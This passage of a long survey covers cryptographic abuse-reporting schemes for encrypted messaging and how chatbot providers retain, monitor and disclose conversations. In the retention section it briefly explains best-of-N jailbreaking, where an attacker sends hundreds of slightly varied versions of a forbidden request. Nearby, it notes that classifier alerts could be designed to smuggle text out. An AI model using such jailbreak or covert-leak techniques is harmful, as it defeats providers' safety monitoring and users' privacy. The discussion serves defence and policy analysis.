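Bob's app could also refuse to confirm a message. Alice could still report Bob's messages, but not the one it didn't confirm. Namavari and Ristenpart suggest notifying Alice's app of delivery and confirmation separately. If Bob's app never confirms one message but keeps sending and confirming others, her app can end the conversation and warn her. She still can't prove to a moderator what Bob did. Even if she showed that the ciphertext decrypts under a certain key, she would also have to prove that Bob's app should have been able to derive that key. Namavari and Ristenpart leave this problem open.

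### The two guarantees

*Transcript reportability* extends sender binding to whole conversations. In the formal game, the attacker controls one participant and exchanges messages with an honest one. The attacker wins if the honest participant's app accepts a set of messages but can't report some selection of them, including messages the honest participant sent. In the quad-counter construction, the attacker has zero chance of winning because the app checks each commitment the same way Judge does later.

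*Transcript integrity* extends receiver binding. Here the attacker controls both participants, while the game keeps a true record of every sending and receiving event. The attacker wins with an accepted report that doesn't fit this record, or with two accepted reports that contradict each other. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that

P(attacker wins) ≤ P(forging a MAC) + P(opening one commitment as two messages)

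A false report therefore requires breaking one of the two components that ordinary franking already relies on.

These proofs assume that the platform counts honestly. They define the true order as the one the platform records, so a platform that recorded false events could make Bob's friendly reply look cruel. As in ordinary franking, the platform must also be the moderator, but participants don't have to trust it with the text of unreported messages.

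### Why the sender can't be the source of the order

Chen and Fischlin made the first attempt to add ordering to franking in 2024. In their scheme, the sender's app attaches to each message a list of what it has sent and received since the other side last confirmed anything. When Alice reports *m*₃, she also reports what Bob's app had listed as received by then. The scheme lets honest participants agree on the order of their messages even if the platform is dishonest. Namavari and Ristenpart, who analyse the scheme at length, note that transcript franking can run on top of a channel with this property.

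The weakness is that Bob's app writes the list. In an attack that always works, Bob waits for *m*₂, sends his cruel reply and attaches a list that mentions only *m*₁. Alice sees him mock her loss, but her report indicates that he hadn't yet received the news.

Namavari and Ristenpart also prove that no scheme can achieve transcript integrity unless the platform stamps the receipt of messages. In both columns of the table, Alice and Bob send their messages in the same order, so a platform that stamps only sending can't tell the columns apart without trusting someone's account. If the attacker picks a column by tossing a coin, any fixed rule for judging the report will be right at most half the time.

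The lists also keep growing if the other side doesn't confirm messages, so the total traffic can increase with the square of the number of messages. The sender commits to the list and the text together, so a reporter can't reveal one without the other. With transcript franking, Alice can withhold the opening of a message and still prove its place in the conversation.

### Storage and groups

The four 64-bit counters take up 32 bytes per conversation, so a billion conversations would need about 32 gigabytes. Keeping the counters up to date is harder. In a large service, any server should be able to handle any message, so stored counters have to be synchronised across the servers.

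Namavari and Ristenpart therefore describe a version in which the participants' devices store the counters. Whenever Bob's app sends or receives a message, it gives the platform the last acknowledgement the app received. The platform checks the MAC, reads the counters, adds one to the right counter and issues a new acknowledgement. Bob can't skip ahead, because he would need an acknowledgement the platform never issued.

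Bob could instead reuse an old acknowledgement. Suppose he has received both of Alice's messages, so his latest counters are (0, 2). To hide that he has seen *m*₂, he presents the older acknowledgement with (0, 1) when he sends *m*₃, and the platform issues one with (1, 1). Both (0, 2) and (1, 1) add up to 2. Bob's total should rise by one with every event, so two different acknowledgements with the same total prove that he reused an old one. Alice's app has both and can report him. This check adds a little data to each message, and the platform now depends on honest users to catch this kind of cheating.

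The scheme also extends to groups, where each member has two counters and the platform issues a separate acknowledgement for each recipient. A full WhatsApp group of 1,024 people would need 2,048 counters, and a single message could produce 1,023 acknowledgements of receipt. Namavari and Ristenpart give no timing measurements for any version, so the computing time the scheme would need on a large service is unknown.

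Order is a particular problem in groups because members may not see the same conversation. *Send and Pretend* (Gegenhuber, Grefner et al., 2026) shows that in WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema, a malicious member could omit, reorder or change messages for selected members without the server or the recipients noticing. In one demonstration, Alice saw the original details of a meeting, Bob saw a different time and place, and Carol received nothing. The same method could help someone evade moderation by sending a harmful link to some members and a harmless one to the rest. Group transcript franking would help a moderator compare what members received, because if the acknowledgements for Bob and Carol contain the same franking tag, both received the same text. Without Carol's acknowledgement, Bob's report proves only what Bob received.

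### Revealing part of a message

Sometimes the abusive message itself contains private material. A long message from Bob might contain a threat in one sentence and details of Alice's health in another. With ordinary franking, Alice has to reveal the whole message to report the threat, because the platform can check the commitment only against the complete text.

Leontiadis and Vaudenay's *Private Message Franking with After Opening Privacy* divides the message into blocks. The sender's app commits to each block with its own key, and the platform stamps every commitment. Alice reveals only the blocks that contain the threat and their keys. The platform can verify those blocks but learns nothing about the text of the others.

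This scheme requires a commitment and a stamp for every block. If blocks, commitments and stamps are all 256 bits long, the commitments and the stamps each take up as much space as the message. Checking a report takes less work, since the amount depends on how many blocks Alice reveals. Leontiadis and Vaudenay designed a second scheme, in which the work of checking grows with the logarithm of the total number of blocks.

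Partial opening lets a recipient leave out context even within a single message. If Bob wrote "I would never say that I will hurt you" and a block began at the second "I", Alice could report only "I will hurt you". Leontiadis and Vaudenay accept that technical means can't stop a recipient from revealing harmless blocks. In their first scheme, the platform's stamp doesn't cover a block's position, so a dishonest recipient could also present blocks in the wrong order.

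A mailing-list post, *Provable (private) conversation while allowing (somewhat) precise redaction*, suggests fixing the order by having the sender commit to each word or line and then sign all the commitments in sequence. But a signature removes the third-party deniability that Facebook's design protects.

### How much context people want to share

Many platforms automatically collect the messages around a reported one, which helps moderators but may expose things the reporter wants to keep private. Namavari and Ristenpart cite a 2023 study by Leijie Wang and others, which found that users want more control over which parts of a private conversation moderators see.

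Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply legal theory to the question in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*. In *inquisitorial* courts, such as Germany's, the judge takes the lead in gathering evidence. In *adversarial* courts, such as those in the United States, the opposing sides gather evidence and present it to a neutral judge. Wang and colleagues argue that online reporting is mostly inquisitorial, because moderators control the investigation and users have little say. They favour giving users more control over the evidence, as adversarial courts do, while guarding against abuse.

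The researchers reviewed research on reporting systems and on the two legal models, and interviewed five moderators and seven users who had reported someone or been reported on Discord, a chat platform. They also examined how people might abuse the proposed designs. Discord's community moderators are easier to reach than a company's own staff. They can't read direct messages between members, so they depend on reports much as moderators of an encrypted service do.

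The study describes a conflict between users, who may want to leave out parts of a conversation to protect their privacy, and moderators, who may worry that reporters choose only the evidence that favours them. A user who shares too little risks losing the case. Wang and colleagues recommend that a report contain only enough for a decision, but how much is enough depends on the case. Twelve interviews about one platform can reveal this conflict, but not how common it is or how many messages moderators typically need. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that 47% of people who have experienced harassment do not report their harasser, but that figure doesn't separate privacy concerns from other reasons, such as the belief that reporting is useless.

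Transcript franking would let Alice leave messages out of her report while still showing the moderator where the gaps were. But moderators might treat every gap as suspicious. Alice would then feel pressure to disclose the whole conversation, and the option to leave messages out would be worth little to her. Namavari and Ristenpart consider presenting causal order clearly to users and moderators an unsolved problem.

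A moderator who finds a gap can ask Alice for the missing messages first, because transcript franking lets her prove her case without Bob's help. The moderator could also ask Bob, who may have good reason to fill the gap, but Wang and colleagues warn that involving the accused person can reveal who made the report and invite retaliation that a platform can hardly prevent.

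## Who can verify a report

In transcript franking, as in Facebook's original protocol, the stamp is a MAC, so only the company that holds the key can check a report. This protects people when someone steals their messages. If a thief copies Ben's phone and publishes a message in which Ana told him about an illness, she can still deny having written it, because the tags prove nothing to readers. Signed email lacks this protection, so *KeyForge* (2019) proposes email signatures that outsiders can forge after a while, so that old stolen mail no longer proves anything.

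The drawback is that Ben can't use the tags to prove to a court, a regulator or a journalist that Ana sent the threat. They have to ask Facebook and trust its answer. Even if Facebook gave the court its key, KF, the court would still have to trust Facebook, which could have used the key to stamp a message that Ana never sent. A court can still consider other evidence, such as Ben's testimony or an examination of his phone.

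Ana can no longer deny to Facebook that she sent the message. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation under end-to-end encryption, calls this a "subtle cost" of franking. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on who holds the key. Facebook has little at stake in a dispute between two users, but a developer that judged reports about its own model would have an interest in the outcome.

### When the platform doesn't know the sender

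Facebook can put Ana's name in the stamp only because it sees which account sent the message. Some services are designed not to collect this information. Signal's *sealed sender* feature, for example, hides the sender's identity from Signal's servers. A stamp from such a service could confirm only that somebody sent Ben a message.

Ana's app could put her name inside the commitment, but Carl could then put Ana's name inside his own message, and the platform would stamp it without noticing. Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues point out in *Asymmetric Message Franking* (2019) that adding her name this way does not tie Ana's identity to the text. A digital signature would, but anyone could verify it. They therefore started from the *designated-verifier signature*, which cryptographers had published in 1996 and which convinces one chosen person and nobody else.

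The method relies on a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise a fixed public value *g* to a power but practically impossible to work out the power from the result. Ana has a secret number *a* and a public key *A* = *g*^*a*. The moderator has a secret number *k* and a public key *K* = *g*^*k*. To sign a message, Ana's app picks a random number *r* and computes two values:

*E* = *g*^*r* and *J* = *K*^*r*

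The moderator can test them by raising *E* to the power *k*. The result should equal *J*, since both are *g*^(*kr*). Ana's app also attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The app computes the proof from the message, so it won't fit any other text. The statement is:

"I know the secret number behind *A*, or I know a number *j* such that *J* = *g*^*j*."

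Ana's app proves this using *a*. Carl doesn't know *a*, but he can choose *j* himself, set *J* = *g*^*j* and prove the second half. To anyone without *k*, his forgery looks just like Ana's signature, so she can deny having signed anything. But Carl can't find an *E* that matches his *J*, so his forgery fails the moderator's test.

Ben can't run the moderator's test, so a modified app could send him a threat with values that fail it, and the moderator would reject his report. Tyagi and colleagues prevent this by adding a further proof, which shows Ben that the sender's app made *E* and *J* correctly. Ben could fake this proof using his own secret key, so it can convince him but no one else. His app discards a message if the proof fails, much as Facebook's app discards one with a false franking tag.

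The scheme provides three kinds of deniability:

- **Universal deniability:** someone with none of the secret keys involved can make a forgery that looks genuine to others without those keys.
- **Receiver compromise deniability:** someone with Ben's key can make one that looks genuine even to others who have his key.
- **Judge compromise deniability:** someone with the moderator's key can make one that looks genuine even to others who have that key.

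If a hacker published the moderator's key and its old reports, readers still couldn't tell whether Ana had written the messages or someone with the key had invented them. The moderator can invent messages too, so anyone who relies on its word must trust it not to. A scheme can offer only limited deniability, because if Ben could make a forgery that fooled the moderator, he could frame Ana.

A signature consists of nine group elements and six numbers, and takes up less than 500 bytes. The first implementation took less than 10 milliseconds for each operation. Tyagi and colleagues tried it with Twitter's private messages. Twitter only had to carry the messages, while a separate moderation service used an automated tool to score how toxic a reported message was.

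### Splitting a message between servers

*Hecate*, by Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, makes asymmetric franking faster and keeps it compatible with sealed sender. It moves some of the work to an exchange between the sender's app and the moderator that can happen before the sender writes a message.

In *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing*, Eskandarian (2024) found a more efficient method for services that split each message between several servers. With two servers and the encrypted message 1011, Ana's app might send a randomly chosen 0110 to one server and 1101 to the other. Each *share* looks random by itself, but combining the two bit by bit (0 where they agree, 1 where they differ) gives 1011. The servers then shuffle everyone's messages together so that no server can link senders to recipients.

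Ana's app has to connect to the servers to upload the shares, so they can identify her at that point. In *shared franking*, one of the servers is also the moderator, and it stamps the message before the shuffle. The other server sends the moderator a hash of its share. The moderator then computes a MAC over this hash, its own share of the franking tag, and the context, which includes Ana's name. The moderator can't read the message because it has only one share.

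The shuffle can change the shares while preserving the message they add up to, so Ben may receive different shares from the ones the moderator stamped. Ana's app therefore generates the original shares from a random seed and includes the seed in the encrypted message, so Ben's app can recreate them. A dishonest sender could include the wrong seed, and a dishonest server could damage the stamp. Ben's app can't check the stamp itself, so the moderator adds a checksum, which is a hash of the stamped data and the stamp. If the checksum doesn't match, the app rejects the message before Ben sees it.

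Eskandarian proves that the other servers can't forge reports or help a sender evade them, even if they work with each other and with dishonest users. But they can stop the service from working by refusing to take part.

Eskandarian compared the schemes on one desktop processor. Times in the table are in microseconds (millionths of a second) for a message of about 1 KB, and sizes are the amount of data franking adds to the message. The shared franking figures are for two servers.

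| | Facebook's method | Shared franking | Hecate | Asymmetric franking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before writing | none | none | 29.5 | none |
| Sending | 3.7 | 6.4 | 16.4 | about 230 |
| Server processing | 1.1 | 1.6 for the moderator, 0.4 for the other server | 15.7 | none |
| Reading | 2.1 | 5.2 | 100.1 | about 230 |
| Checking a report | 2.6 | 3.3 | 102.8 | about 230 |
| Data added when sending | 92 bytes | 124 bytes | 380 bytes | 489 bytes |
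| Data added to a report | 128 bytes | 144 bytes | 380 bytes | 489 bytes |

Shared franking is fast because it uses only hashes, MACs and ordinary encryption, whereas Hecate uses digital signatures and asymmetric franking uses zero-knowledge proofs. Eskandarian reports that shared franking cuts server processing by a factor of 22.6 compared with Hecate, or 7.9 if you exclude the work Hecate does before a message is written.

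Asymmetric franking would be less of a burden in use than the ratios imply. Nobody would notice a delay of 230 microseconds when sending a message, and at that speed a single processor core could check more than 4,000 reports a second, far faster than human moderators could read them.

Shared franking also works only with services that already split messages. Some of these also hide which mailbox a message goes to, so their servers must process every mailbox for each message. Eskandarian measured one extra calculation per mailbox at 0.75 microseconds. With a million mailboxes, that calculation alone would take 0.75 seconds of processor time per message, so Eskandarian recommends this version only for small groups, such as a class or a seminar.

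The problem is harder if Ben doesn't know who is writing to him, because his report would tell the moderator the sender's name. Ben could also work with a dishonest server to learn the name himself. Eskandarian considers this kind of reporting unsuitable for general-purpose messaging.

*Onion Franking* (Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian) applies a similar idea to services that pass a message along a chain of servers, each removing one layer of encryption. The first server can identify the sender, so it makes the stamp and later checks reports. The prototype was more than ten times as fast as the best earlier scheme for such services at every step.

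### Moderators outside the platform

In shared and onion franking, the moderator has to run one of the servers that handle messages. A messaging company might prefer to let an independent organisation judge reports. The company could share KF with that organisation, but the company could still check any report and forge stamps that the organisation would accept.

Gregoire and colleagues offer a simple scheme for this arrangement in *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports*. It requires no more work from users' devices than the method WhatsApp and Messenger use, but the platform's servers have to do more. They also show that using an outside moderator always requires this extra server work.

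Gregoire and colleagues then extend the idea to several moderators. The platform vets a list of moderators, and users choose from it for the messages they send. This creates two new problems. A moderator should be able to verify only the reports meant for it, so messages must remain deniable towards the platform and all other moderators. The choice of moderator can also reveal something about the user. For example, choosing one that specialises in a particular religious community would suggest something about the user's beliefs. Gregoire and colleagues propose several protocols that balance security and speed differently, and in many cases these are at least as fast as earlier schemes with one moderator.

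Letting the sender choose the moderator is risky because someone who plans to harass people will prefer a lenient one, so careful vetting is important. The sender's choice does little harm if every moderator on the list applies a reasonable minimum standard, but if even one is careless, abusers could choose that one.

*Interoperable Symmetric Message Franking* (Ortega Pérez, Ristenpart and Len, 2025) lets the recipient choose which provider receives a report. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large messaging apps to let their users exchange encrypted messages with users of other services. When Ana uses one service and Ben another, her message passes through her provider's servers and then his, and Ben can report it to either company. This suits victims better, because Ben can avoid a provider that he expects to side with Ana. The security definitions allow for one of the companies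 to be dishonest.

### Enforcing a decision

Suppose an outside moderator verifies Ben's report and decides that Ana should be barred from messaging people. On Messenger, Meta could suspend her account. But a company that can't tell who is messaging whom on its platform may be unable to enforce the decision, or may not want the responsibility. When several companies run a network together, it may be unclear which of them should act.

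*Orca* (2021), an earlier system by Tyagi, Len and colleagues, lets the platform check that a sender is not on a blocklist without learning who the sender is. The platform can also check that the recipient will be able to identify the sender. Both checks rely on a new type of *group signature*, which shows that the signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed.

*Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) removes the platform from enforcement. It uses credentials, which are digital proofs of good standing that can be revoked. Without the platform, revoking Ana's credential presumably takes effect when other people's apps stop accepting her messages. The effectiveness of a ban would then also depend on how hard it is for her to get a new credential under another name.

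The reporting part builds on asymmetric franking, so it works even if the platform doesn't know who is talking to whom. Compared with the original scheme, it cuts the moderator's computation for checking a report by a factor of six and the amount of data by a factor of seven. The moderator has considerable power because the platform doesn't verify reports, judge them or carry out the decisions. A moderator that revoked credentials unfairly could exclude people from conversations, and a platform that knew nothing about the reports would have difficulty correcting this.

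| Design | Who stamps or signs | Who verifies | Whom users must trust | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's protocol | Platform | Platform | Platform, to judge honestly | Platform: who writes to whom, and the text of reported messages |
| Asymmetric franking | Sender's app | Moderator | Moderator, to judge honestly and not to forge signatures | Platform: nothing from franking. Moderator: the sender and text of reported messages |
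| Shared franking | Moderator's server | Moderator | Moderator, to judge honestly; at least one server, not to pool information with the rest | Servers: who is sending, but not to whom. Moderator: the sender and text of reported messages |
| Onion franking | First server | First server | First server, to judge honestly; the servers, not all to collude | First server: who is sending, and the text of reported messages |
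| Several vetted moderators | Platform | Moderator the sender chose | Platform, to vet moderators; moderator, to judge honestly | Platform: who writes to whom. Moderator: reports meant for it |
| Enforcement by credentials | Sender's app | Outside moderator | Moderator, to judge and revoke honestly | Platform: nothing from reports. Moderator: the sender and text of reported messages |

### Is franking a form of traceability?

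*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, was a response to an article in which WhatsApp maintained that tracing who sent a particular message breaks end-to-end encryption. Facebook was then in a legal dispute with the Indian government over demands for such tracing. Kobeissi replied that Facebook had already built the foundations for traceability. Reporting a message is voluntary, but the app and the platform compute the two tags for every message.

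Kobeissi also described how a government might trace a text it already knows. It would submit the text with the nonce, the stamp and the context, and Facebook would check them exactly as it checks an abuse report. Sorting the tags by date would then reveal who sent the text first.

The difficulty is that Facebook doesn't have the nonce until a recipient hands it over. A government can guess the text of a popular rumour, but not the nonce. Sorting by date doesn't help much either, because it finds only the earliest message for which someone has supplied a nonce.

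Kobeissi acknowledges that tracing would require "minor changes" to the app. The app could, for example, send Facebook every nonce, or compute the nonce from the text. Either change might take only a few lines of code, but Facebook could then test guesses at any message's text against its franking tag, so the tag would no longer hide what people write. Facebook would also have to store everyone's tags.

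A report, by contrast, ties a text to Ana's account. *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that this doesn't violate end-to-end encryption, because a participant has chosen to disclose the message. This is convincing when Ben chooses to report a threat, but less so when he has no choice. If the police seize his phone, they may find the message, nonce, stamp and context. They could then order Facebook to run the check. Without franking, Ana could more easily claim that Ben had made the message up. Kobeissi's objection is strongest here, although the police would still need Ben's phone and Facebook's cooperation.

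The check also doesn't depend on what the message says, so it works as well for a joke about a president as for a threat. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking*, by Huang, Lai and colleagues, criticises existing schemes partly because a moderator can use them against any message, legal or not, and proposes a version that works only for illegal ones.

Some systems are designed for *source tracking*, which uses a report about a forwarded message to identify the person who first sent it. Franking can't do this. Eskandarian treats source tracking as a separate problem, although the techniques overlap. *Outside Looking In* warns that newer variants of franking could break the promise of end-to-end encryption, and asks services to explain exactly what their version guarantees. The law is also unsettled. *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, a US legal analysis, asks whether a platform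 that helps detect abuse in encrypted messages is unlawfully intercepting them.

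## What private chatbot services keep and disclose

Most chatbot companies can read the conversations they process, unlike platforms that carry encrypted messages. Whether a company can check a report therefore depends on how long it keeps the text and who may look at it. These rules differ by account type, and the companies changed several of them during 2026.

### Consumers and businesses

Chatbot developers make their strictest privacy promises to businesses. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the company also keeps prompts and answers from the Free, Pro and Max plans of its chatbot, Claude. An ordinary user therefore has less privacy than someone whose employer has negotiated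 special terms, but the developer is more likely to be able to look up a harmful answer that the user received.

That chance is smaller for people who use an operator's product built on a developer's model. According to *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for businesses that use its programming interface, OpenAI by default keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. The man with bromism reached hospital after taking bromide for three months. If he had asked an operator's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably have deleted its log of the exchange before anyone knew he was ill.

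Some features store text separately from these logs. One part of OpenAI's API keeps conversations until the chatbot's operator deletes them, while another, Chat Completions, stores almost nothing beyond the 30-day log. The operator chooses which to use, and users will rarely know which it chose.

Zero data retention removes the log as well. OpenAI promises this to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), with exceptions. Some features store data even when zero data retention is on. If a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. Its servers may also hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice. Neither the images nor the intermediate results would normally help anyone verify a reported answer.

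### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Under the new rule, it kept prompts and outputs from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and any later models with similar abilities for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Businesses that wanted zero data retention could still use older models. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

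Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A system that keeps no record of each request after answering it can't detect this pattern, nor can it detect espionage or extortion campaigns split into many innocent-looking steps.

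By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each time they opened it. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data. When customers used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, their data was retained there instead of at Anthropic.

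On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Under the new system, the data needed for safety monitoring stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers got zero data retention back for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

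For someone reporting a harmful answer, who holds the log matters more than how long it is kept. A 30-day log at Anthropic would let the company check a report made within that time. If the operator holds the log instead, Anthropic has to ask for it, and the operator may have reasons to want the complaint to fail.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI faced the same problem of attacks spread over many requests. In August 2026, it previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, which was still in force at the time. OpenAI published a technical white paper on 22 September and began introducing the system for business customers in phases. Consumer versions of ChatGPT are not included.

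Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's instructions to customers, explains what happens to an exchange:

1. A safety classifier refers a suspicious exchange for further examination. A sampling rule also picks some others.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set the storage to delete them sooner.
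3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
4. When the automated system finds a problem, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert, but none of the text.

Automated systems can then look for patterns across related exchanges. The Next Web gives the example of several questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing a cyberattack.

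OpenAI staff don't see the text even when the system flags it. According to OpenAI's announcement, customers investigate alerts with the information in their own systems and can choose to share some of it with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a decision or help investigate abuse (reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in zero data retention for its AI*, 2026).

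Private Safety Processing is one of several arrangements OpenAI offers or can impose. The table compares what would remain available under each for checking a reported answer. It omits text that particular features store.

| Arrangement | What happens to the text | What OpenAI could compare with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI logs it for up to 30 days | The log |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI keeps none of it | Nothing |
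| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges go to the customer's storage for 30 days, encrypted | Nothing, unless the customer shares its record |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI keeps encrypted logs | Logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag, and staff may review them | The exchange, if a classifier flagged it |

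Customers don't fully control which row applies to them. OpenAI can replace zero data retention with one of the last two arrangements for particular models and customers, after notifying the customer in writing. It can impose Safety Retention only if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Even an alert without any text reveals something about the conversation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI limits how much each review can reveal, but that the total over repeated reviews remains an open issue. If an alert could take 16 different values, a number chosen for illustration, it would carry at most 4 bits of information, but 1,000 alerts could carry up to 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of plain text. A classifier working as intended would reveal far less, so the limit matters mainly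 if someone designs the signals to smuggle text out.

This kind of detection can't replace a user's report. A classifier flags exchanges for attention, but OpenAI built the system to find customers who misuse the model, and a person who asks in good faith about cutting down on salt isn't misusing it. If neither the classifier nor the sampling rule selected the bromide answer, the system would write no record of it, however badly the answer later hurt someone. Any record it did write would belong to the operator, and the man who received the answer would have no access to it. Franking instead lets the recipient decide what to report.

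### How Meta's Private Processing works

OpenAI and Anthropic process readable text and then restrict who keeps it. Meta designed Private Processing, a system for AI features in WhatsApp, so that the company never has readable text. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version, 20 October 2026) describes the system in detail. The system's first features summarised unread messages and suggested wording, but the paper now also covers conversations with a chatbot. The paper doesn't mention Incognito Chat, WhatsApp's private mode for talking to Meta AI, by name, so it doesn't establish when that mode deletes a conversation from the phone.

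Suppose a WhatsApp user asks what to use instead of table salt. The phone and the servers go through these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose app it is.
2. The phone encrypts a connection request and sends it through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly. The relay knows the phone's network address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta.
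3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a machine with a TEE. The gateway doesn't know who is asking, so a dishonest employee can't direct one chosen person to a compromised machine.
4. The TEE sends the phone an encryption key and an attestation, which must contain a random number that the phone has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old one.
5. The phone checks that the attested software appears in a log maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It also checks that Meta hasn't revoked the software and that the approval hasn't expired. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
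6. The phone encrypts the question so that only this TEE can read it. The model writes its answer, and the TEE encrypts it for the phone.

The phone gets the keys for the second step from Fastly rather than directly from Meta, because Meta could otherwise give one person a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests. The anonymity is strongest while the gateway is choosing a machine. For some features the phone then contacts the chosen machine directly, and Meta may see the phone's network address, though still not the question.

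The public log makes it hard for Meta to change the software secretly. To run a version that copied conversations, Meta would have to enter it in the log first, and anyone could later see that it had existed. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs listed in the log, so they can check what the software around the model does with a question. It doesn't release the models or the system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that shape its answers.

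The TEE keeps nothing after it answers. It has no database, and Meta has turned off the cache that would normally preserve intermediate results between requests, so the phone sends the entire conversation again with each follow-up question. The phone therefore holds the only lasting readable copy, and if the user deletes the conversation, nobody can recover it from Meta.

This allows the same forgery as the synthetic turns in Anthropic's interface, except that the person making the report controls the history instead of an operator. A user with a modified app could send an invented history, and the TEE has no earlier copy to compare it with.

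### What leaves the TEE

Engineers still have to find out why a server has crashed, so some information must leave. The white paper describes several channels:

- **Text logs.** Programs inside the TEE write ordinary log messages, and a filter lets out only those that match an approved list of patterns. The attestation covers the filter, so Meta can't loosen it unnoticed.
- **Structured logs.** These have fixed fields, such as a request number, the type of operation and the class of error. The program removes sensitive data from error traces before sending them.
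- **Numerical measurements.** These include counts of requests and errors, processor use, and the temperature of the GPUs, the chips that run the model.
- **Remote diagnostics.** Engineers can't log in to the machine, but a small program inside it answers a restricted set of technical queries. It limits how often engineers can make some of them, to reduce the risk of leaks.

The machine runs without filtering only between its launch and the creation of its encryption keys. No user can connect during this period, and the machine can't return to this state later.

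None of these channels is meant to carry questions or answers, and none lets users complain. Meta's white paper invites feedback from users and researchers, but the contact it gives is for the bug bounty programme. WhatsApp lets users export a record of their interactions with Private Processing. The white paper doesn't describe a stamp like Messenger's for the model's answers.

Some models inside the TEE may classify what users write, but Meta says it has designed the system so that it can't infer their results, even from the amount of data passing between the programs. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which allows the category and severity of an alert to be disclosed. It also means Meta would not find out if a classifier inside the TEE identified the bromide answer as dangerous.

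Web searches are the main exception to this secrecy. If a question requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. The model can send five queries of up to 100 characters each per question, or up to 500 characters in total. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn searching off. Meta would learn from a query about sodium bromide that somebody had asked about it, but not who asked or what the model replied.

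### Why this falls short of end-to-end encryption

Meta says Private Processing is meant to give the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption. The comparison is generous, because a machine in Meta's own data centre decrypts the user's question, so privacy depends on the hardware preventing Meta from reading it.

The white paper describes several gaps in the hardware's protection. AMD, which makes the processors, doesn't promise protection against some *side-channel attacks*, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect evidence such as how a program uses shared memory. The Nvidia GPUs that run the model don't encrypt their main memory, or the connections between them when several share the work. Meta says these connections are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. This makes an attack expensive today, but a government or a determined insider could have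 the equipment built. Meta is considering newer Nvidia hardware that encrypts the connections.

The white paper quotes a definition under which a TEE protects data even from people with physical access to the hardware, but its own list of threats includes physical attacks as a remaining risk, which Meta reduces by guarding its data centres. The list is more realistic than the definition, and it agrees with Allen and colleagues' warning about physical access. Meta also excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it tries to defeat.

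Confer, a chatbot launched by Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, also relies on TEEs and remote attestation, so it depends on hardware makers in the same basic way.

Private Processing still protects users much better than a promise not to look at their data. An insider would have to defeat the hardware's protections, and the anonymous routing would make it hard to target a particular user. But a successful physical attack might leave no trace visible to users. With end-to-end encryption, physical access to the messaging server isn't enough to read the messages.

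### Recording every disclosure

A service that lets no information out can't investigate when something goes wrong, but if it lets some out, it has to convince users that it isn't taking more than it admits. Shiina and colleagues at the Japanese company Acompany propose a compromise called CORDE. Users' data stays inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) by default. It may leave only after the system has *declared* it by recording exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The user can read this record later.

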